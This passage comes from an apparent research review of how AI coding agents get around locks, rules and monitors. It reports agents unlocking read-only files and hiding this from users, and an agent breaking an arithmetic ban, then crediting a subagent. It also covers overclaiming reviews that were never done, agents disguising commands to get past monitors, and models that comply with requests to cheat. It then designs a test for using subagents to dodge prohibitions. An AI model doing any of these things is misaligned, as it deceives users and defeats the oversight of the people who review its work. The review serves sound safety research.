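*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, November 2026) came closer to testing that, and used newer models. Lim and Neo took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model simulate the user and the tool results from there. The agent then needed to edit a file and received a read-only error. With no written rule, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Terra most often.

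Lim and Neo then repeated the runs with a rule in the project's instruction file against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, with no violations in 100 runs each, though by the Wilson interval their true rates could still be as high as about 4%. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs, with an interval of about 8% to 21%.

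These results largely support the objection for two of the three models. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently treated the bare error as a fault to repair, and respected the lock once somebody told them it was intentional. But GPT-5.6 Terra took this assumption further in one run without the rule. After its first attempt to unlock the file failed, it found a second protection that someone would normally have to set on purpose. It removed that too, described each step as routine maintenance and never told the user that it had left the file unlocked.

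The objection does not excuse Kimi K3. In one run, the model called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded, "I need to work around it." Another of the 13 runs is more ambiguous, because Kimi K3 tried to change the file's permissions before rereading the rule, then left the file alone and put the new code in a file it was allowed to edit. Trying to change the permissions broke the rule, but many developers would have been happy with what it did next.

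The two studies cannot show whether newer models behave better. Lim and Neo tested no Claude model, used a broader rule in a different place, and counted attempts to unlock the file, which CircumEval leaves out. Their set-up had no real file. DeepSeek V4 Flash simulated the tool results and also judged the runs. A human reviewer agreed with its verdict in all eight locked-file cases that the reviewer could decide, which is reassuring, but eight cases is a small sample.

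CircumEval's rates after the plain request are therefore best read as measuring how agents treat an unexplained lock. They are still useful to a developer who relies on read-only files for protection, because an agent can bypass the protected code whatever it believes about the lock. Kimi K3's 13 runs and the edited tests in ImpossibleBench are better evidence that agents disobey a stated rule.

### Why agents work around locks

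Agrawal and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to strong instruction-following. The user asks for a passing test, so the agent treats a lock as an obstacle and assumes that reporting it could not make the test pass would mean failing the task. An instruction to stop and report makes stopping part of the task, which would explain why that instruction worked. They also suspect that training contributes, because it rewards coding models for passing tests and seldom for repairing a fault and then accepting a failed test.

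*why do models task game* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that instruction-following is the whole explanation. It studies task gaming, in which an agent only appears to complete a task. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code sometimes overrode explicit instructions to undo their work, or kept improving code after being told that no more work was necessary. An agent that only did what the user asked would have stopped. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's task gaming depended partly on whether it believed anyone would check. None of these experiments involved a locked file, but they suggest a future version of CircumEval should vary what the agent believes about review.

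*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026), which tested newer coding models but not OpenAI's GPT series, offers some support for the training explanation. Nearly every model tried to find the answer to a hard programming problem instead of working it out, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. The models kept trying even though the researchers had blocked these sources. The researchers interpret this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers. The attempts were most common on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Difficulty may therefore affect agents looking for a leaked answer differently from agents trying to satisfy a faulty test.

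## Experiments with agents that direct other agents

Agents differ widely in how readily they start subagents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models long file-review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 started subagents in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. Four open-weight models did so in 45 to 74 of 100 runs. Grok 4.6 did so in five runs, all on the same job. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three GPT-5.6 models never did.

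These rates depend on the harness as well as the model. Every model that delegated often, including the four open-weight ones, ran in Claude Code, while the GPT, Gemini and Grok models ran in their own developers' harnesses. Even the zero for Opus 5 may come from the harness. Smyth and colleagues cite a bug report in which a user wrote that the version of Claude Code used in the experiment gave Opus 5, and no other model, an instruction not to call subagents unless the user asked for them.

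The study is mainly about overclaiming, in which an agent reports having reviewed files that it never opened. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 left a review incomplete, they explicitly overclaimed in 24 of 43 runs with subagents (56%) and 63 of 85 without (74%). This difference does not show that subagents make agents more honest, because the agents chose when to delegate and did so more on some jobs than on others. They may have delegated more on jobs where agents seldom overclaim anyway. The comparison also excludes complete reviews, which were far more common with subagents (62 of 105 runs) than without (10 of 95), so the 43 incomplete runs are not typical of runs with subagents.

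To keep the models' own choice to delegate from skewing the comparison, Smyth and colleagues told six models either to use subagents or to work alone in 1,200 further runs. For Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 together, the apparent benefit of delegating disappeared. They overclaimed in 63% of incomplete reviews when working alone and 66% when delegating. Across all six models, subagents raised the average share of files that agents opened from 87% to 97%. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report did not mention the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A user therefore can't rely on an orchestrator's report to learn what its subagents did.

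The experiment also tested a simple prohibition on delegation. Agents were told to work alone in 600 runs, and none started a subagent. Opus 5 and the GPT models would probably not have started one anyway, so only the 200 runs of Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 are informative. For those runs, the upper Wilson limit on the rate of disobedience is about 2%. The agents had little reason to disobey, though, because they could do all the work themselves.

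### A rule that required a subagent

In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* (2026), Alejandro Wainstock studied the reverse arrangement, in which an agent had to delegate a task and was forbidden to do it itself. Wainstock used a currency-conversion agent from a Google and Kaggle tutorial of November 2025. Under its instructions, the agent is "strictly prohibited from performing any arithmetic calculations" itself and must use a calculation subagent. It must also stop and explain the problem if a tool returns the status "error".

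A user asks the agent to convert 1,250 dollars into Indian rupees. The agent looks up the fee and the exchange rate and calls the subagent, which sometimes returns only code or a message that it has processed the request. In 16 of the first 20 runs where this happened, Gemini 3 Pro gave the user a final amount that no tool had returned, so it must have done the calculation itself. The Wilson interval for this 80% rate is about 58% to 92%, and the rate covers only what the agent did after the subagent had failed. Rates for all the models tested ranged from 65% to 100%. The models produced 102 of these violations in total, and only two of the answers, both by GPT-4o-mini, included a warning that something had gone wrong.

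Wainstock then ran Gemini 3 Pro with eight versions of the instructions, including the original, and two altered subagents. One subagent always returned the "processed" message, and the other always returned code without a result. One version of the instructions dropped the line about errors, and five others reworded it, moved it or both. The most effective version ended with a broader instruction to stop and explain if any tool failed. With that version, Gemini never broke the rule in 20 runs with the "processed" message. It still broke the rule in some runs with the code, but less often than with any other version. With every version, Gemini broke the rule more often when it received code than when it received the message.

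Wainstock calls this "scheming-lite", meaning behaviour consistent with knowingly pursuing a misaligned goal or exploiting a reward, and found no sign of long-term planning. The evidence comes from Gemini's reasoning in some runs, where it acknowledges the rule, considers admitting that the tool is broken, and discusses what an evaluator could see. In some answers, Gemini also credits the subagent with the calculation.

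A commenter on the post thought confusion was more likely. The instructions tell the agent to use the subagent "to generate Python code", so a subagent that returned code had done what the instructions described. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available, so the commenter repeated the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whichever subagent it had, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rule in every run with the original instructions and in none with a clearer version. Wainstock replied that the ban on arithmetic was never ambiguous, and that confusion about the tool doesn't explain why the agent hid what it had done. The clearer version also changed several things, including what the agent should prioritise.

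The commenter's explanation accounts well for the arithmetic, because the instructions also required a full breakdown of the conversion, and an agent whose subagent returned no numbers could not obey all of them. As in CircumEval, the violations stopped when the instructions made clear that the agent should report the problem instead of finishing the task. Falsely crediting the subagent is harder to excuse, but Wainstock selected the quotations from Gemini's reasoning and did not count how often each kind occurred.

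### Whether the receiving agent refuses

An orchestrator can break a rule through a subagent only if the subagent complies. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation, with people giving the orders, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

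About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a simple program, about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each possible roll, and about 50% when they chose example data to train the program. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The researchers had predicted that people would cheat more if they didn't have to spell out the cheating.

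The experiments used language models only when people wrote their instructions in ordinary English. About a quarter of those instructions asked for some cheating, far fewer than when people used the dial, and people asked human assistants and models for about the same amount. The models were more likely to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. In a second task, which involved under-reporting income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the time. Human assistants complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

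Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the person's request. When the same ban appeared in the model's standing instructions instead, every model except GPT-4 still usually cheated. An orchestrator would therefore do better to repeat a prohibition in each brief than to rely on the subagent's standing instructions. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how often current models comply.

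In a later test, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 harmful tasks, such as exposing private data, and disguised each as routine office or maintenance work (*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*). In some runs, a planning agent turned the task into steps for a second agent, whose instructions said that the planner had "validated and approved" it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent receiving the task complied.

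| Receiving model | Plain request | Disguised request | Disguised request through an approving planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 64% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 36% | 50% | 57% |

Gemini was the safest model when given a plain request, but it complied more than four times as often at the end of the chain. GPT-4o-mini's overall compliance rate did not change, because the disguise made it comply more often but refusals by its planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, offset the increase. When this planner received plain requests, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6% of the cases that the planner refused and 79% of those that the planner turned into steps. Some of that difference may arise because the planner refused the most blatant tasks, which GPT-4o-mini might have refused too.

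Telling the receiving agent to evaluate the task independently, instead of saying that the planner had approved it, cut compliance from 60% to 13% for a GPT model and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. Liu and colleagues tested small, older models that could only write text, so "complying" often meant giving detailed instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and two other judges put compliance 13 to 28 percentage points lower. When the researchers added 84 more tasks, the effect of the disguise held up for every model except Claude, but the effect of the planner's approval is much less certain.

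Two other studies suggest that models defer to other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran malicious commands at another agent's request, including models that had refused the same commands from a user. According to *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents given a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests. Models do not always defer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less when its instructions said the planner had approved the task.

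All of these requests were for something dishonest or unsafe, whereas a request to correct the rounding in tax.py looks like ordinary work. Whether a subagent refuses that request probably depends on whether the developer's prohibition reached it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents took no forbidden actions when they received a constraint intact, but took one in 61% of cases when the handoff message weakened the constraint in a way the study calls ownership deferral. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites several other 2026 studies in which constraints disappeared as agents divided up a task, with no attacker involved.

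### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents may produce a result that a single agent would have corrected, even if every agent does its own part properly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

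The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how far to sacrifice each. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. In the second task, a news recommender faced a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent, based on about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

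| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either gap by testing a single agent, or predicted the gap on one task by testing a team only on the other.

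Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. They then estimated the single agent's average advantage over the team before and after adjusting for these three behaviours. On the sepsis task it fell from 0.241 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the behaviours accounted for

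(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

of the advantage. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, and that result was not statistically significant.

The 84% probably does not reflect causation alone. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, but they could not assign the three behaviours, so something else may have led both to more fixing and to a better score. The model that labelled the transcripts also received each run's final score. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the score may still have influenced which passages it picked out.

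The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document. The lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and able to change any file, and the project manager wrote the document before dividing the work. Averaged across the models, the combination raised the team's sepsis score by 32 points, more than the single agent's 24-point advantage. On the news task, it made up 8.5 points of the team's 12-point deficit. The lead alone added 26 points on sepsis but fewer than two on news, while the document alone added 15 on sepsis and five on news. A group chat helped some models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

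Using a safety lead in the shop would require care, because an agent that may change any file may also change tax.py. The safety document would avoid this problem, since it would give every coder the developer's prohibition without giving any of them more access.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have barred an agent from an action and then let it start a subagent without that restriction. Apart from reports of real use such as the Gemini case, the closest evidence comes from studies that each cover part of this process.

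| Part of an indirect violation | Closest evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a subagent | Smyth and colleagues | The review work was not off limits to the agent |
| The agent breaks a rule about who does the work | Wainstock | The agent did a subagent's job, not the reverse |
| The brief weakens the prohibition | *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* | The result concerns lost constraints, not deliberate evasion |
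| The subagent complies | Köbis and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | The requests were dishonest or harmful, and the models are older |
| Nobody corrects the result | Srinivasan and colleagues | The agents faced conflicting goals, not a prohibition |

Multiplying these rates together would not reliably estimate how often the whole sequence happens, because they come from different models and tasks. An agent that has just been blocked may delegate much more or much less often than one with a long list of files to read. *Aligning AI Teams* comes close to the right structure, since the project manager had no file-editing tools and the coders did. But the manager was supposed to have the coders edit files, so its delegation was legitimate.

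*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether an agent will use a power it has but should not use. In its experiment, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release on a shared system. Each agent's written assignment makes it responsible for its own release, but the system also lets it cancel the other agent's jobs.

Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, and whether the list included the payoff. When the list omitted interference, no agent interfered in 624 runs, although the tool was available throughout. When the agents were competing and the list included both interference and the payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. An orchestrator's harness may similarly list a subagent that can edit files,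 so a direct test would have to control the contents of that list.

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs of the same set-up. That is encouraging, but their stated reason was mostly the harm to the other agent, not the limits of their own assignment. Asking a subagent to correct a rounding error in tax.py would not obviously harm anyone, so the same models might do it.

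## How to build and score a test for indirect violations

The missing experiment, which pairs a restricted agent with an unrestricted subagent, would be fairly easy to set up. The harder parts are deciding what counts as a violation, detecting every way an agent could commit one, and ruling out innocent explanations. The test described here is an illustration, and its results are invented.

### An illustrative test

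The shop keeps its checkout settings in a file, checkout.toml. One setting is wrong, so a test fails, and the user asks an orchestrator to make the test pass. The harness blocks any edit the orchestrator makes to checkout.toml, and a sandbox stops the orchestrator's commands and scripts from writing to the file. The orchestrator can start a subagent that manages the shop's settings.

The researcher varies three things, which gives eight conditions. The subagent can either write to checkout.toml or only read it. The rule forbids either an act ("Do not use the edit tool on checkout.toml") or an outcome ("checkout.toml must not change"). The instructions either omit delegation or include the sentence "The settings subagent may change this file if you ask it to." The table gives the verdict when the orchestrator gets the subagent to change the file.

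| Rule | Delegation not mentioned | Delegation expressly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Unclear, so count it separately | Legitimate |
| Outcome | Violation | Legitimate |

When the orchestrator has permission to delegate, delegating doesn't break the rule, but these runs show whether it knows how to delegate. Models differ in which requests they refuse, so the researcher would have the subagent carry out any clear request that its tools allow. A low violation rate then reflects the orchestrator's restraint rather than refusals by the subagent.

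In every condition, the orchestrator has a tool that ends the run and sends the user a report. The tool's description has to be neutral. In CircumEval, an instruction to stop and report brought every rate to zero. If the description told the orchestrator to use the tool whenever it met a locked file, the test would mostly measure whether it follows that instruction.

Each condition has 100 runs, five for each of 20 different faults, so that one odd task cannot decide the result. The researcher also needs to check that the conditions differ only as planned. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares coding agents that had a rules file, a neutral file or no file. At three of its four boundaries, an error in the run script left a technical gate in place for every run with the rules file or no file, and only runs with the neutral file ever went without it. Comparing the files at those boundaries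 would therefore have mixed up the effect of the file with that of the gate.

### What to record

The researcher should compare every file before and after the run, not just checkout.toml. The comparison should include files that Git does not track, which the first scorer in *Door's Locked, Try the Window* overlooked. In the coding tasks of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations, the agent may modify one target file but may not create, delete or modify any other, and checking a rule like that requires a full comparison.

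A changed file does not show what changed it, so the researcher should log every process that starts during the run, along with its parent (the process that started it). If checkout.toml changes, the chain of parents should lead back to a command from the orchestrator, a command from the subagent or something unrelated to either.

Files that run later need a separate check. The comparison will show a new scheduled job or an altered release script, but not what that job or script does. After the agent finishes, the researcher can run these files in a copy of the shop and see whether checkout.toml changes there.

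The researcher should also record what the orchestrator knew and asked for, by keeping the messages between the agents word for word and logging rejected attempts with their times.

### Scoring attempts, violations and disclosure

A single "violation rate" would hide important differences between runs, so the test needs three scores. An attempt is any action the orchestrator takes to get the file changed. A completed violation is an unauthorised change that the agents caused, whether or not the orchestrator aimed for it. Disclosure is a mention of the attempt or the change in the final message to the user. The table shows these scores for four runs under the outcome rule, with delegation unmentioned.

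| What happens | Attempt | Completed violation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator reports the locked file and stops | No | No | Not applicable |
| It asks a read-only subagent for the edit, which fails, and tells the user | Yes | No | Yes |
| It asks for the edit, the subagent makes it, and the report says only that the test passes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It asks only for a passing test, the subagent edits the file, and the report says so | No | Yes | Yes |

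Separate scores also prevent some disputes about partly finished actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks about fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Human reviewers failed these runs for partial compliance, but some judge models passed them because the agent had not finished the task. With separate scores, such a run counts as an attempt without a completed violation.

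### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A file comparison shows whether checkout.toml changed. Deciding whether the orchestrator asked for the change is harder, because it might write "sort out the rounding settings" in a brief without naming the file. With 800 runs to label, most researchers would use a judge, a model that reads each finished run and labels it.

Suppose the judge looks for attempts under the outcome rule, with delegation unmentioned. It flags 4 of 100 runs when the subagent can only read the file and 19 of 100 when the subagent can write to it. Suppose also that the judge has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the runs that contain an attempt, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it passes 95% of the runs that don't. Its false-negative rate is therefore 10% and its false-positive rate 5%. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms:

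observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When the subagent can write to the file, this gives

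(0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.85 ≈ 16%

When it can only read the file, the result is −0.01 / 0.85, or about −1%. A rate can't be negative, so the researcher would report zero. This judge would wrongly flag about 5 of 100 runs that contained no attempts, so 4 flags are no evidence of any attempts.

A judge's raw count generally overstates rare behaviour and understates common behaviour. For this judge, the dividing line is a true rate of one in three. Indirect violations may well be rare in newer models, so uncorrected rates will often be too high.

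The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the researcher estimates from runs that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test runs and these labelled runs. If people had labelled 100 runs with an attempt and 100 without, the interval would be about 7% to 27% for the subagent that can write and 0% to 7% for the one that can't. At rates this low, false alarms contribute much more to the uncertainty than missed attempts, so labelling more runs without an attempt would narrow the interval more than labelling more runs with one.

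The judge may also make more mistakes in one condition than in the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one estimate of a judge's accuracy to several models can bias a comparison between them, and the same could happen when comparing two conditions. Runs with a capable subagent may contain more messages, giving the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If the judge's specificity in those runs were really 85%, the corrected rate would be 0.04 / 0.75, or about 5% instead of 16%. The researcher should therefore have people label runs from both conditions.

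Real judges can also be much worse than this one. In the joint exercise, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, automated checkers flagged 31 possible bugs in the agents' code. The researcher read each one without knowing which condition it came from and found that all 31 were false alarms.

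A person could easily review all 23 flags in the illustrative test. That would remove the false alarms but not reveal the attempts the judge missed, so the person should also read a random sample of unflagged runs.

### Fixed rules, simulators and spoken refusals

Researchers can score a test without a judge if a simple program can check the rule. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a scripted conversation about a fault in a web application. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program searched the report for the required and forbidden text.

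Gamage collected 4,416 runs in March and April 2026. In the version without extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any conversation length.

A text search gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it finds only text that matches its pattern. Gamage's search for bullet points matches any line that starts with a hyphen or an asterisk followed by a space, so it would also count a list copied from a configuration file. In the illustrative test, a text search would catch a brief that contained "checkout.toml" but miss one that contained only "sort out the rounding settings".

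In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) combined fixed rules with a model judge. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a simulated mailbox and a goal it could protect only by doing harm. In one case, the model had to avoid going offline for ten minutes, which required sending confidential model weights to an outsider. Fixed rules in the simulator determined whether each tool call took effect. The judge then read the log, including rejected calls, and labelled the run as harmful, a refusal or neither.

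The model acted harmfully in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated the facts and named the harmful action, and in 25.4% when it had to work out the action. When it also had to find the facts in the mailbox, the rate was only 2.8%. Each rate is based on 1,880 runs. The 2.8% looks reassuring until it is split into two parts:

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × harmful share of those runs

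For the mailbox runs, this is about 16% × 18%. The other 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so the low rate is weak evidence of the model's restraint. A researcher running the checkout test should likewise report how many orchestrators discovered that checkout.toml was the problem.

The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 25 of 30 runs, but on only 6 of the 10 runs where the model had to infer the harmful action. In three of the five disagreements, the model had sent a polite request that the judge counted as a threat. Jaipersaud and Creager also labelled each run by its final decision, so a harmful attempt followed by a refusal counted as a refusal. That suits a study of final decisions, but a test of indirect violations should score the earlier attempt separately.

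An agent's own statements are a poor substitute for this record. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what six models said with what they did when users tried to extract sensitive data. The requests came from six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and many used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Fixed rules checked every tool call before the harness could block it, and a pattern-matching program checked the model's final message for a refusal.

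The GAP benchmark produced 17,420 usable runs in February 2026. Even when the instructions stressed safety, 219 runs contained both a forbidden tool call and a refusal. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe these models as refusing and acting at the same time, which overstates what they measured. The final message comes after all the tool calls, so a model that fetched patient records, saw what they were and declined to share them would get the same score as one that pretended to have refused from the start. They acknowledge this problem. In the checkout test, the times of calls and messages would help show whether the agent changed its mind, and the disclosure score would show whether it admitted what it had already done.

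The benchmark's results also support scoring attempts separately from completed violations. Blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, although the study could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. Counting only successful calls would have made the models look better behaved when blocking was on.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested their fixed rules on 3,887 legitimate requests, and the rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of them. The false-positive rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, so applying a single correction to all the models would have been misleading. In the checkout test, the runs where the user allows delegation provide a similar check. If the judge counts the delegated edits in those runs as violations, it is missing the user's permission.

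### Forgetting, misreading, lack of skill and recognising the test

Suppose the orchestrator gets the subagent to change checkout.toml in 16% of runs under the outcome rule. These may be deliberate workarounds, or the orchestrator may have forgotten the rule during a long run. Gamage's results for Mistral Large 3 make forgetting plausible, but they are weaker evidence that models forget prohibitions in general. The same model avoided the word "however" in at least 90% of runs at every length, and Qwen 3.5 failed to end its responses with a required phrase in more than half of its runs. The rules also covered only formatting, and a model that has used bullet points once may simply copy its earlier style.

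To distinguish forgetting from a knowing workaround, the researcher can repeat the rule just before the agent has to decide. The error message is the obvious place to do this, and could say that checkout.toml must not change. If the violations stop, the agent had probably lost track of the rule. If the agent reads the message and still asks the subagent to make the edit, forgetting no longer explains the violation well. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at intervals for the same reason, although none of the study's three conditions tested this.

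An agent can also remember a rule word for word and misunderstand it, as the currency agent may have done with its ambiguous instructions. The researcher can tell misreading from a knowing workaround by comparing the agent's behavior under the act rule and the outcome rule. An orchestrator that delegates the edit only under the act rule has probably taken that rule literally, which may be reasonable. For a stricter comparison, the researcher can add that the file must not change "by any route, including through other agents".

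It would also help to ask the model whether a subagent's edit would break the rule. The researcher should do this in separate runs, because the question would alert the agent to the workaround. If the model reliably answers yes but still delegates the edit during the task, it probably did not misread the rule.

Lack of skill can make an agent look obedient. An orchestrator that can't brief a subagent will never break the rule through one. In GAP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs with neutral instructions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models, so most of Claude's apparent advantage came from using tools less. That may still make it safer in practice, but it doesn't show that Claude was better at telling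 forbidden calls from permitted ones. Seah and colleagues also found that agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks in English, partly because of faults in the simulated tools.

Runs that expressly allow delegation help show whether the orchestrator is obeying the rule or is simply unable to break it. If it gets the file changed in 90 of 100 runs with permission and in none without, it is probably obeying the rule. If it gets the file changed in only 5 of 100 runs with permission, the absence of changes without permission is very weak evidence of obedience.

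An agent that recognises the test may behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the joint exercise, one agent created a false identity for a benefits-number application and then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The reviewers found at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation. They blamed much of this on the design of the tools, such as a simulated search tool that did not accept the search terms that work on the real GitHub.

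A realistic shop, with working tools and an ordinary history of changes, is the best protection against the agent assuming that nothing is at stake. The researcher can then compare runs whose instructions describe the shop as a disposable copy with runs that present it as live. If the agent delegates the forbidden edit only in the disposable copy, it may have decided that the rule didn't matter there. If it does so equally often in both, a belief that nothing was at stake is a less likely explanation. Reading the agent's messages for mentions of a test would also help, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this explanation is the hardest of the four to rule out.

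## What logs and incident reports from real use show

Logs and incident reports show whether agents get around restrictions that researchers did not set up as a test. They contain reported cases of every route described so far, including the one that no published experiment has tested, in which a restricted agent uses another agent to carry out the forbidden action. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents get around restrictions, because nobody knows how many agents had the chance.

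### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published findings from the monitor that watches the coding agents its employees use in their daily work. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It reads each agent's whole trajectory, including the tool calls and the reasoning the agent writes before acting, and sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It reviews actions only after they happen, so it can report them but not block them.

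OpenAI found that models sometimes called other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions. This finding is closer to the missing experiment than any laboratory result, and OpenAI had the full logs, which are stronger evidence than a user's screenshot. Agents also disguised commands to get them past monitors and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no sabotage or scheming, and described the agents as too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of the user's goal.

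The monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many of those alerts came from employees testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in at most about 1 in 20,000 trajectories. That figure includes deliberate tests and every kind of moderate misbehaviour, so it does not measure the rate of indirect violations. The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest comes from local or custom set-ups. If the same share applies to trajectories, up to 20,000 were not monitored, twenty times the number of alerts.

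One concern with using the newest model as the monitor is that it might not report copies of itself if it had begun to scheme. The OpenAI researcher who announced the findings agreed that the company has to watch for collusion, but still preferred the most capable models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour seen so far comes mainly from an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. OpenAI also reviews each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

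There is less evidence that the monitor catches agents that try to hide. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus others, but employees report only what they notice. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to plan a way past the monitor, and current models would probably reveal that plan in their reasoning. OpenAI was also making deliberate attacks on the monitor a high priority.

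### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

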